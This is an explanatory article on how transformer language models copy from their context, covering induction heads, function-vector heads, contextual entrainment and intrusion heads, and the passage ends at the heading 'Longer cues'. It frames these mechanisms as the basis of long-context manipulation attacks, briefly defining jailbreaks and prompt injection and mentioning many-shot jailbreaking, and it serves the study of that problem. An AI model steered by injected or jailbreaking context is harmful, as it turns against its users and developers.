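# In-context copying in language models and its role in long-context manipulation attacks

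## How does a language model copy from its own context?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's context is all the text it has available when it produces a token. In a chat assistant, the context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user attached and the part of the answer already generated. The context window is the largest context a model can accept.

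Names, phrases and lines of code often recur within a text. A language model can therefore often predict the next token by in-context copying, which means finding an earlier passage that matches the most recent text and continuing as that passage did. This requires no change to the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards.

Copying is one part of in-context learning, a term researchers use in two senses. In the narrower sense, a model performs a task on a new case after a user puts a few worked examples, called "shots", into its context. In the broader sense, a model predicts tokens late in a context better than tokens near its start. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the broader sense in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, an influential Anthropic study. They measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the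 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

Because the context steers the model so strongly, attackers can manipulate the model through text without changing its weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection places instructions in material that the user wanted the model only to process, such as a web page or an email.

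### Attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the context. The vector starts out representing only the token at that position, and each of the model's layers then adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from other positions. Then a small network called an MLP transforms each position's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the vector as a shared channel that all components read from and write to. Copying depends on this channel because it lets a head in a later layer use what a head in an earlier layer wrote.

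Each head has its own learned matrices, which turn the vector at a position into three shorter ones. The query represents the features that count as a match for the current position. The key represents the features that a position offers for matching, and the value holds the content that the head will pass on from it. To score position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the current query $q$ with the key $k_j$ and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention shares:

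$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

An attention head averages the values at the current position and all earlier positions, weighting each by its share of the attention. It then adds a transformed version of the result to the vector at the current position.

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their shares of the attention are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best match gets most of the attention, but the others still contribute. If the head doubles all its scores, to 4, 2 and 0, the shares become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Scaling up the scores makes the head more selective, though no share reaches zero. Because the shares always sum to 1, each added position reduces the shares of the others, which matters when there are many positions.

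### The induction circuit

The text "Captain Stone left the harbour at dawn, and by noon Captain" is likely to continue with "Stone". If each word is one token, a transformer can predict this using two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the preceding position and copies information about the token there. The vector at "Stone" still represents "Stone", but it now also encodes that the previous token was "Captain", and the vector at "left" encodes that the previous token was "Stone".

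The later head is the induction head. At the final "Captain", its query represents the current token, the cue, and its keys are computed from the marks. The query best matches the key at "Stone", whose mark is "preceded by Captain". The head gives that position a large share of its attention, copies its value, and raises the score that the model converts into the probability of "Stone". *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) treats the key matrix as an associative memory, a table that pairs each mark with the token it stands for. This pairing lets the head match "preceded by Captain" with "Captain", although the model stores the two in different directions of its vectors.

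If A came before B earlier in the context, this procedure makes B more likely after the next A, whatever A and B are. It doesn't depend on the word "Captain" or on any phrase from the training data, so it works as well for a nonsense string as for a name.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this arrangement in the weights of a small model they had trained to give the right label for an item after a list of item-label pairs. Its first layer attended to the previous position, and its second attended to the token whose mark matched the query. They could describe all of training in a simplified version of the model with 19 numbers. Only three grew large, one for each step: attending to the previous item, matching the query, and sending the label to the output. When they trained only those three, the circuit formed just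 as well and slightly sooner.

This copying takes two layers because an attention head computes each score from just two vectors, the one at the current position and the one at the position it is scoring. In the first layer, those vectors hold only the tokens and their positions, so the score between the second "Captain" and "Stone" can't reflect that "Stone" followed the first "Captain". A first-layer head has to add that information to the vector at "Stone" before a second-layer head can use it.

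Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Their proof uses a guessing game. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob holds a number that picks out one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message, after which Bob must name the chosen bit. She does not know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now let the two of them write a sequence together, in which a symbol from Bob precedes each of Alice's bits. Bob writes a question mark before the bit he wants, zeros before the others, and one more question mark at the end. A model that performs induction will answer the final question mark with exactly the bit Bob needs. But in a single layer, the attention sum at that last position splits into terms that depend only on Alice's bits and terms that depend only on Bob's symbols.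 Alice could therefore compress her whole contribution into a few numbers per head and send those. For the message to be long enough, the number of heads $h$, the vector size $m$ and the bits of precision $p$ must satisfy

$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that their product has to grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions suffices, and precision need grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

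The bound describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with input length, and it rules out little at ordinary lengths. Olsson and colleagues trained a small one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a window of 8,192 tokens, so heads times dimensions (9,216) already exceeded the input length. The practical evidence against one layer is that this model never formed induction heads, while all their deeper models did.

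### Measuring induction

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it random tokens and then repeat the same sequence. Grammar and familiar phrases cannot help with random tokens, so a head that finds the right place must be using the repetition. For a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by its repeat, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, define the induction score of a head as

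$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention share that position $s+i$ gives to position $i+1$. With 25 random tokens, position 26 holds the same token as position 1, and a perfect induction head there would give its whole attention to position 2. The score averages this share over the repeat, so it runs from 0 to 1.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scores between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to, and in their larger models they found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its probability.

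The match doesn't have to be exact either. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the attention weights must be very large for the circuit to become a strict count of what followed exact matches. At moderate weights, partial matches also contribute to the prediction, as the lower-scoring positions did in the softmax example.

### The 2022 findings and their limits

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Some of them had already worked out how these heads operate in two-layer models. For the 2022 work, they studied 34 models, from one layer up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, using snapshots saved during training.

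In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning emerged abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before that window, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes in prediction over this period involved repeated text. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

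Two things that appear together may share a cause, so the researchers also tested the connection by changing the architecture. They made each key blend the current token with the previous one, so the model no longer needed a separate head to supply information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier.

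The strongest support came from ablation, which means switching off a component to see what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again, setting one head's output to zero and keeping all attention patterns as recorded. In small models built from attention alone, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for context to help. A higher score therefore may not mean that a model is better at learning from context.

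Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research contributed a replication note on two-layer attention-only models. The Redwood team replaced heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss from deleting each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attended exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore accounts for the previous-token head almost perfectly but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a model this small.

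Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for large models. They did no ablations of their full-scale models because the computation required grows faster than model size. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, against 200 for the small ones, so changes that appeared to happen at the same time were weaker evidence of a link. A head can also matter through its effect on a later MLP, which makes it hard to isolate the head's own contribution by removing it. Finally, they could not rule out that the sudden change marks the point at which a model first learns to chain layers together, with induction heads as one result among several.

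Later work gives stronger support to the claim that induction heads contribute to copying than to the claim that they account for most in-context learning. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing heads with high induction scores impaired a model's ability to recall lists in order more than removing random heads did. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the single best induction head also reduced in-context copying, but switching off the MLP in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect. In the smallest model, the effect was 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP.

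Şahin and colleagues tested the larger claim by training two one-billion-parameter models, one in the usual way and one with a training loss that excluded every token an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair. These made up 31.7% of the tokens. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the first's. Yet across 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate rather than copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after examples for Greece and China, the second model scored 19.5% and the first 20.6%. When the answer never appeared among the examples, the second scored 22.1% and the first 15.1%.

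These are low scores from small models, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Even so, the result undercuts the inference from 2022. Olsson and colleagues had used the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens to track in-context learning in general, but it mostly measured copying. In the model that could not copy well, the gap got worse over training, while the ability to learn tasks from examples developed on much the same schedule as in the ordinary model.

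Other heads evidently handle much of what induction heads do not. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes some that copy whole words or concepts, and function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples show. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads by ablation. In all three model types tested, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. Removing enough induction heads did more harm to the prediction of later tokens in a text.

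## What kinds of copying do large models do?

Large models reuse their context in at least four ways. They repeat a token after a matching cue, which is the induction described above. They carry over the meaning of a whole word or phrase, which they may express in different tokens. They form a summary of the task shown by a set of examples and apply it to a new case. They also raise the probability of tokens that have already appeared, even without a matching cue.

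Researchers have named attention heads after each of these behaviours, but one head can show several. In two Llama models, Feucht and colleagues found that the head that scored highest for copying whole words also scored highest for carrying task summaries.

The evidence for these labels varies in strength. An attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what the head does with it. Attribution estimates how much the head adds to a token's score. The model computes that score by comparing its final vector with a direction that represents the token, so researchers take the dot product of the head's output with the same direction. Later layers can still offset this contribution.

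Ablation tests whether the model depends on a head by removing or replacing the head's output. Setting the output to zero can put later layers in states that never arose in training, so many researchers substitute the head's average output instead. Other heads may make up for the loss, and when researchers remove heads with opposite effects together, the changes can cancel out. Patching inserts a head's output from one run of the model into a run on a different input. If the answer changes to match the first run, that output was enough to carry the information.

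### Whole words and concepts

Copying one token at a time works for exact repetition but not for translation. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" break into different numbers of tokens, so their tokens can't be matched one to one. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

They built prompts in which a random sequence and a multi-token word appeared once and then began to repeat. They took each head's output at the position just before the word's second appearance and patched it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. They then measured the probability of the word's second token one position later. A head that copies only the next token should have little effect on the token after it, so a rise in this probability suggests that the head carries the whole word. To score token-level copying, they used random tokens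 and measured the probability of the next token.

The two rankings had few heads in common, and the two types of head attended to different places. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model was about to repeat the word, the token-level heads attended to "window", while the concept-level heads attended to "ane", the last token, where earlier layers tend to have assembled the word's meaning.

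Ablation further distinguished the two groups of heads. The researchers gave each model a list of ten words and had it produce a second list. Ablating the concept-level heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy verbatim. Ablating the token-level heads left it able to translate but unable to copy nonsense. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either group of heads is enough. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, while the token-level results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

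After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-level heads, models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-2-7b changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and dropped a phrase from the same sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot". These paraphrases are selected examples, not a measured rate, and the researchers chose 32 heads because removing more could stop the copying altogether. Still, the examples show that a model can reproduce the content of earlier text after losing much of its ability to reproduce the wording.

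A patching experiment tested what information the concept-level heads carry. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word. Llama-2-7b then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. When the researchers patched function-vector heads instead, the model kept the original word but switched to the other prompt's output language.

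### Task summaries

A function vector is a summary of a task, such as "give the opposite", that researchers can extract from a model and add to its computation on another prompt. To find the heads that produce it, they average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer show the task, and insert the head's average output. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

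$$P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is its average on intact prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, with induction heads in 12 models of up to seven billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who removes the strongest induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads as well.

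To control for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced ten-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally. Some of the few-shot ability that researchers had credited to induction heads in earlier ablations therefore probably came from heads that act as both types.

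*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that induction heads became gradually more important for later tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing across a context of 4,096 tokens. In two of the three model types, removing induction heads eventually did more damage than removing function-vector heads.

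Function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, and no head made the opposite change. They conjecture that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. The training experiment by Şahin and colleagues is evidence against a strong version of this conjecture, because impaired copying did not delay task learning in their model.

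Task summaries and copying can be stages of one computation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 2-2B with patterns whose third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding the function vector for this rule raised accuracy to 86%, while random vectors of the same size gave only 0.5%. When the researchers also ablated nine heads that turn the rule into a specific token, accuracy fell to 13%. In this task, the summary supplies the rule, and other heads then fetch the item to repeat. This makes it harder to tell whether many-shot jailbreaking relies on task summaries or copying.

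Some heads that respond to the task suppress the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked for the label of a fifth case. Among the candidate function-vector heads, Wang found "writers", which supported the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model on one set of rules, ablating the writers lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups barely changed it, so testing only the combined group would have made these heads look irrelevant.

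Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models were weak to begin with. The 410-million-parameter model rose from 54.6%, barely above chance, to 61.4%. Heads can also change roles between tasks. One group that suppressed correct labels in a rule task supported correct answers in an antonym task.

### Copying without a cue

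Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". If the prompt first states that Iraq is in Asia, "Asia" becomes the most likely continuation. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that putting just the word "Asia" at the start of the prompt also makes the model more likely to answer "Asia". They call this effect contextual entrainment. It differs from induction because the prompt contains no earlier copy of the cue for an attention head to match.

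*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the effect as a change in log-probability. For a context $c$, a query $q$ and any token $w$ that appears in $c$, the following difference is positive on average:

$$\log P(w \mid c, q) - \log P(w \mid q)$$

Niu and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models by adding prefixes to factual queries. Each prefix was a fact of the same type as the query, an unrelated fact, or one random word, such as "Promotion". In every model and condition, the token from the prefix became more likely, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Most of these tokens started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a random word usually remains an unlikely answer even after a hundredfold rise. Entrainment is more dangerous when the repeated token was already plausible, as "Asia" was.

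Meaning also affects the size of the effect. The false statement that Japan is in Africa raised the score of "Africa" more than the true statement that Japan is in Asia raised the score of "Asia", and this pattern held in all five models. Extra context sometimes helps. When prompted for the language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B first favoured completions such as "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" once the prompt included an earlier sentence about Russian in Russia.

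To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an adjustable on-off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. On average, the distracting token ranked about 1,757th among the model's predictions without the prefix and 38th with it. With the prefix present and the 36 heads turned off, it ranked about 1,289th. Accuracy on other tasks mostly changed little.

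Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads on 15 types of fact. Each search selected between 30 and 110 heads, and the sets differed, so they concluded that the heads are specific to the type of fact. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this by searching for heads on one type of fact and ablating them on others. Their 19 types included capitals, colours, parts of objects and kinds of animal. A distractor reduces the correct answer's lead over the distracting one, and they measured success as the share of this reduction that ablation undid.

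A set of 80 heads chosen on a mixture of all types scored 1.46, compared with 1.40 for sets chosen separately for each type. The mixed set shared about 33 heads with each specific set on average, compared with about six expected by chance. Heads that few of the separate searches selected had almost no effect, scoring 0.08. Most of the effect therefore comes from heads that the sets share, although a set still worked best on the type of fact used to find it.

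A score above 1 means that the ablation left the correct answer further ahead than it had been before the distractor was added, which complicates a simple reading of these results. The search rewarded any widening of that lead, so it could also select heads that weaken the competing answer for reasons unrelated to entrainment. Zheng and Shi caution that ablation identifies useful components but doesn't show how the model settles the competition between answers.

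### Retrieval heads and false induction heads

Two other labels come from particular tests. Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads with a "needle in a haystack" task, in which a model has to find one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones. Suppose that the model is generating token $y_t$. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the criterion, a head counts as copying if the position with its largest attention share holds that same token:

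$$y_t = x_j, \qquad j = \arg\max_i a_{t,i}$$

The head's retrieval score is how often this happens for the tokens of the answer. *DySCO* (2026) reports that under 5% of heads pass. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) recounts that masking these heads sharply reduced factual accuracy over long contexts, while masking other heads did not. It distinguishes retrieval heads, which find the passage that answers a question, from induction heads, which follow a repeated token.

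The score does not draw this distinction. An induction head that repeats a passage also attends to the token the model is about to produce, so it can pass the same test. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test finds only strict copying, so it can overlook heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a relevant passage.

The idea of false induction heads comes from an earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). The study gave language models classification examples with systematically swapped labels, so that every item of one class carried the label of another. With 40 such examples, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct ones. As the number of examples grew, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label they had taught.

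The researchers then applied the model's final scoring step to its intermediate layers. Up to about layer 13 of GPT-J, accuracy was similar whether the examples had correct or incorrect labels, but it diverged in later layers. Zeroing the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with incorrect labels from 37% to 48% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about one point. The same kind of intervention did not help the larger GPT-NeoX.

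Halawi and colleagues defined a false induction head by three properties: it attends to the labels of earlier examples, attends more to labels attached to the same class as the current item, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to. They used the first two properties to select five heads in GPT-J on a toy task about plants, sports and animals. Ablating these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across 14 other datasets. Attribution confirmed the third property, since the heads raised the false label's score relative to the true label's by an average of 6.5 points, compared with roughly zero for random heads. When only half the labels were wrong, ablation closed an average of 15% of the gap, and on some datasets the gap grew.

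These heads match on the class of an item rather than on an exact token, so "tomato" can serve as the cue for "beet". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) extends the idea to addition problems whose answers are all one too high. A model first computes the true sum, then adds the extra one that the examples imply. The paper also identifies other groups of heads involved in following false examples, so the five in GPT-J are probably only part of the mechanism.

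### The Intrusion Pathway

Entrainment explains why a distracting word becomes more likely, but it doesn't fully explain why the correct answer loses support. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which the softmax converts into a probability. If the logit of "computers" rises, the probability of "Berlin" falls even if its own logit stays the same, because probabilities must sum to 1. But Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that the correct answer's logit usually falls too, and they tried to work out why.

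In their running example, the model must name the capital of Germany. A prefix stating the answer raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8, and a related fact, that Paris is the capital of France, raised it by 1.8. A contradictory prefix naming Munich as the capital lowered it by 2.6. Irrelevant prefixes also lowered it: "Computers are useful" by 1.1, a longer sentence about computers by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" by 0.2.

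Averages over many factual questions were mostly smaller and varied by model:

| Model | Prefix that states the answer | Short unrelated fact | Unrelated paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.77 | −1.45 | −1.88 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.50 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.96 | +0.52 | −0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.69 | −0.53 | −1.23 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.68 | −0.38 | −1.72 |

Qwen was an exception, since a short unrelated fact helped it. In general, the damage levelled off once the prefix reached about 50 tokens. The damage was similar when the unrelated text came after the question instead of before it.

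Kukreja and colleagues traced how information moved through the model. MLPs still added facts about Germany at the position of "Germany", so the prefix had not erased those facts. They also added associated information at the positions of irrelevant words. Certain heads then copied words from the prefix to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers removed the matching cue, these heads still did 7% to 26% of their copying, compared with at most 4% for induction heads. The researchers call the remaining copying "parroting".

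This copying did not account for the lost support. Blocking eight copying heads from the irrelevant prefix changed the correct answer's logit by about 0.01 or less in four models, and by 0.1 in Pythia. Middle-layer heads that pick out answers of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals, gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention. Replacing the output of all the middle-layer heads with their output on the bare question restored 41% to 90% of the lost score in the four models other than Qwen. But when the prefix contained the answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the prefix's benefit in those models.

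The researchers therefore searched for individual heads that attend to the irrelevant prefix and also give the correct answer less support when it is present. They scored each head by

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \,\max\!\left(0,\; g_i^{\text{bare}} - g_i^{\text{prefix}}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the head's attention share on the prefix in example $i$, and $g_i$ is its attributed support for the correct answer without and with the prefix. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the prefix and its support drops from 0.5 to 0.2, that example contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

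This score guarantees that the selected heads lose support for the answer on the examples used to choose them, but it does not determine where the loss comes from. On new questions, the researchers split each head's output into the part from the prefix and the part from everything else, mainly the question. The prefix part promoted distracting words but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer, so the loss came from the other part. In GPT-2 XL, attributed support for the answer fell by 2.95, of which only 0.04 came from the prefix part. In Qwen, total support fell by 0.25 even though the prefix part slightly favoured the answer.

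So the heads draw less support for "Berlin" from the question, and the word "Computers" does not push "Berlin" down directly. Much of this loss disappeared when the researchers used neutral filler of the same length as the baseline instead of the bare question, which suggests that much of it comes from adding any text at all. The effect also varies greatly in size. In Llama and Mistral, the selected heads' attributed support fell by only 0.06 and 0.07.

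Blocking the heads' attention to the prefix can help by preventing them from copying its words and by strengthening what they take from the question. The second effect occurs because attention shares must sum to 1, so the remaining shares grow. If a head was giving 20% of its attention to the prefix, blocking that attention multiplies the remaining contributions by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads in each of four models, around 1% of the total, and left out heads that also retrieve helpful information. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same heads on four harder tasks: two sets of maths problems, questions that require combining several passages, and biomedical questions. Masking these heads' attention to the context recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking a top-20 set that included heads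 that also retrieve helpful information recovered only 30.5%.

They compared this with an oracle, a method that uses information unavailable in practice. At each step, they replaced the model's vector at the last position in one late layer with the vector from a run without the distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, so nearly all the damage was reversible at that layer. The method isn't a practical fix because it requires a clean version of the input, which could be given to the model directly.

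Recovery varies widely around the 57% average. With eight irrelevant passages added, Llama's accuracy on the multi-passage questions fell from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four passages, masking made no difference to Llama's accuracy and lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%. The biomedical result is uncertain because recovery is 63% in the main results but 45% in an appendix that compares all the methods on the same conditions. Using the lower figure would lower the overall average to about 52%.

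A larger problem is that the proposed mechanism does not fully explain the practical result. On the simple factual questions, irrelevant prefixes lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama by 1.5 to 1.9, and masking the ten heads raised it by only about 0.01. Yet masking recovered much of Llama's accuracy on harder tasks. It may work there for reasons that the analysis of simple questions missed, perhaps because the distractors in those tasks resemble the useful passages.

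The relation between intrusion heads and entrainment heads is also unclear. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. But two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence that the two groups are distinct.

The mask requires access to the model's internals and a marked boundary around the context, and it does not distinguish relevant parts of that context from irrelevant ones. When an irrelevant prefix and a helpful one appeared together, blocking a larger set of 20 intrusion heads from attending to the two prefixes made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Kukreja and colleagues tested ordinary distractors, not text an attacker had written to steer the model.

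## What happens to copying when the cue recurs or lies far back?

Suppose a report mentions Captain Stone, Captain Reyes, Captain Okafor, Captain Lind and Captain Marsh, and then "Captain" appears a sixth time. An induction head that scores positions only by whether "Captain" precedes them gives all five names equal scores. After the softmax, each name gets at most a fifth of the head's attention, so the head makes every name somewhat more likely but none very likely.

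The head can break the tie by favouring matches at certain positions, such as the most recent one, or by matching on more of the preceding text. If the current text reads "replied Captain" and only Okafor's name followed those two words earlier, "Okafor" matches on two tokens and the other names on one.

### One earlier occurrence

The simplest case is a cue that has occurred only once before. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations in meaning, such as "blue" with "sky". A model that spread all its probability evenly over the list would give each word 0.2%.

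The tests covered base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the cue was repeated, five of the eight versions clearly favoured the word that had followed it earlier. The base version of Mistral tended to repeat the cue itself, and both versions of Llama showed only a slight preference for the following word. People doing similar tasks tend to recall neighbouring words on both sides, but these models almost exclusively favoured the next one.

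The researchers then removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, or 100 random heads from outside the top 300. This is how the probability of the next word in the list changed in the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | 1 random head removed | 100 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
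| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

Removing random heads increased the preference in all four, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against copying. The exception was the base version of Gemma, whose preference fell from 7.1% to 0.5% without 100 random heads and to 0.2% without 100 induction heads. Removing only 20 random heads did about as much damage as removing 20 induction heads. Removing 100 heads is also a large intervention, since Mistral has only 1,024.

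The difference was clearer when the models had to use the list. After ten examples of a 14-letter list and its repetition, the instruction-tuned Llama followed a letter with the correct next one with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this probability to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads.

### Several occurrences

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose among several matches. They repeated one cue 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 times, with ten random tokens after each occurrence, and ended the prompt with the cue once more. They then measured the probability of each successor (a token that had directly followed the cue), again averaging over thousands of random prompts, so any difference between early and late successors had to come from position.

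They tested the same four instruction-tuned transformers and three state-space and recurrent models: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma. These three compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory instead of storing a vector for every position.

In all seven models, the successors were more likely than the other random tokens, but the favoured position varied. Mistral favoured later successors, Falcon-Mamba earlier ones, and RecurrentGemma those at both ends. Gemma favoured the middle with few repetitions and the end with many. Changing the spacing between repetitions also changed which positions were favoured. The models therefore did not consistently favour the latest match.

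Each successor also became less likely as the number of successors grew. On the study's graphs, Mistral's probability for each successor fell from roughly 5% with three successors to 0.3% with 40. The total stayed between about 12% and 15%, so the successors split a nearly constant share almost equally. In Gemma, the probability of each successor fell from roughly 10% to 0.02% and the total fell from around 30% to about 1%, which means Gemma largely stopped copying. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more matches from the effect of a longer prompt, because the prompt also grew from 34 tokens to 441.

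Differences between heads may help explain why position affects copying differently across models. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third roughly equally to all of them. A model's overall preference would then depend on which heads contribute most to its prediction. This short study covered only a few heads in one small model, and it measured attention, not the effect on the output.

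### Longer cues

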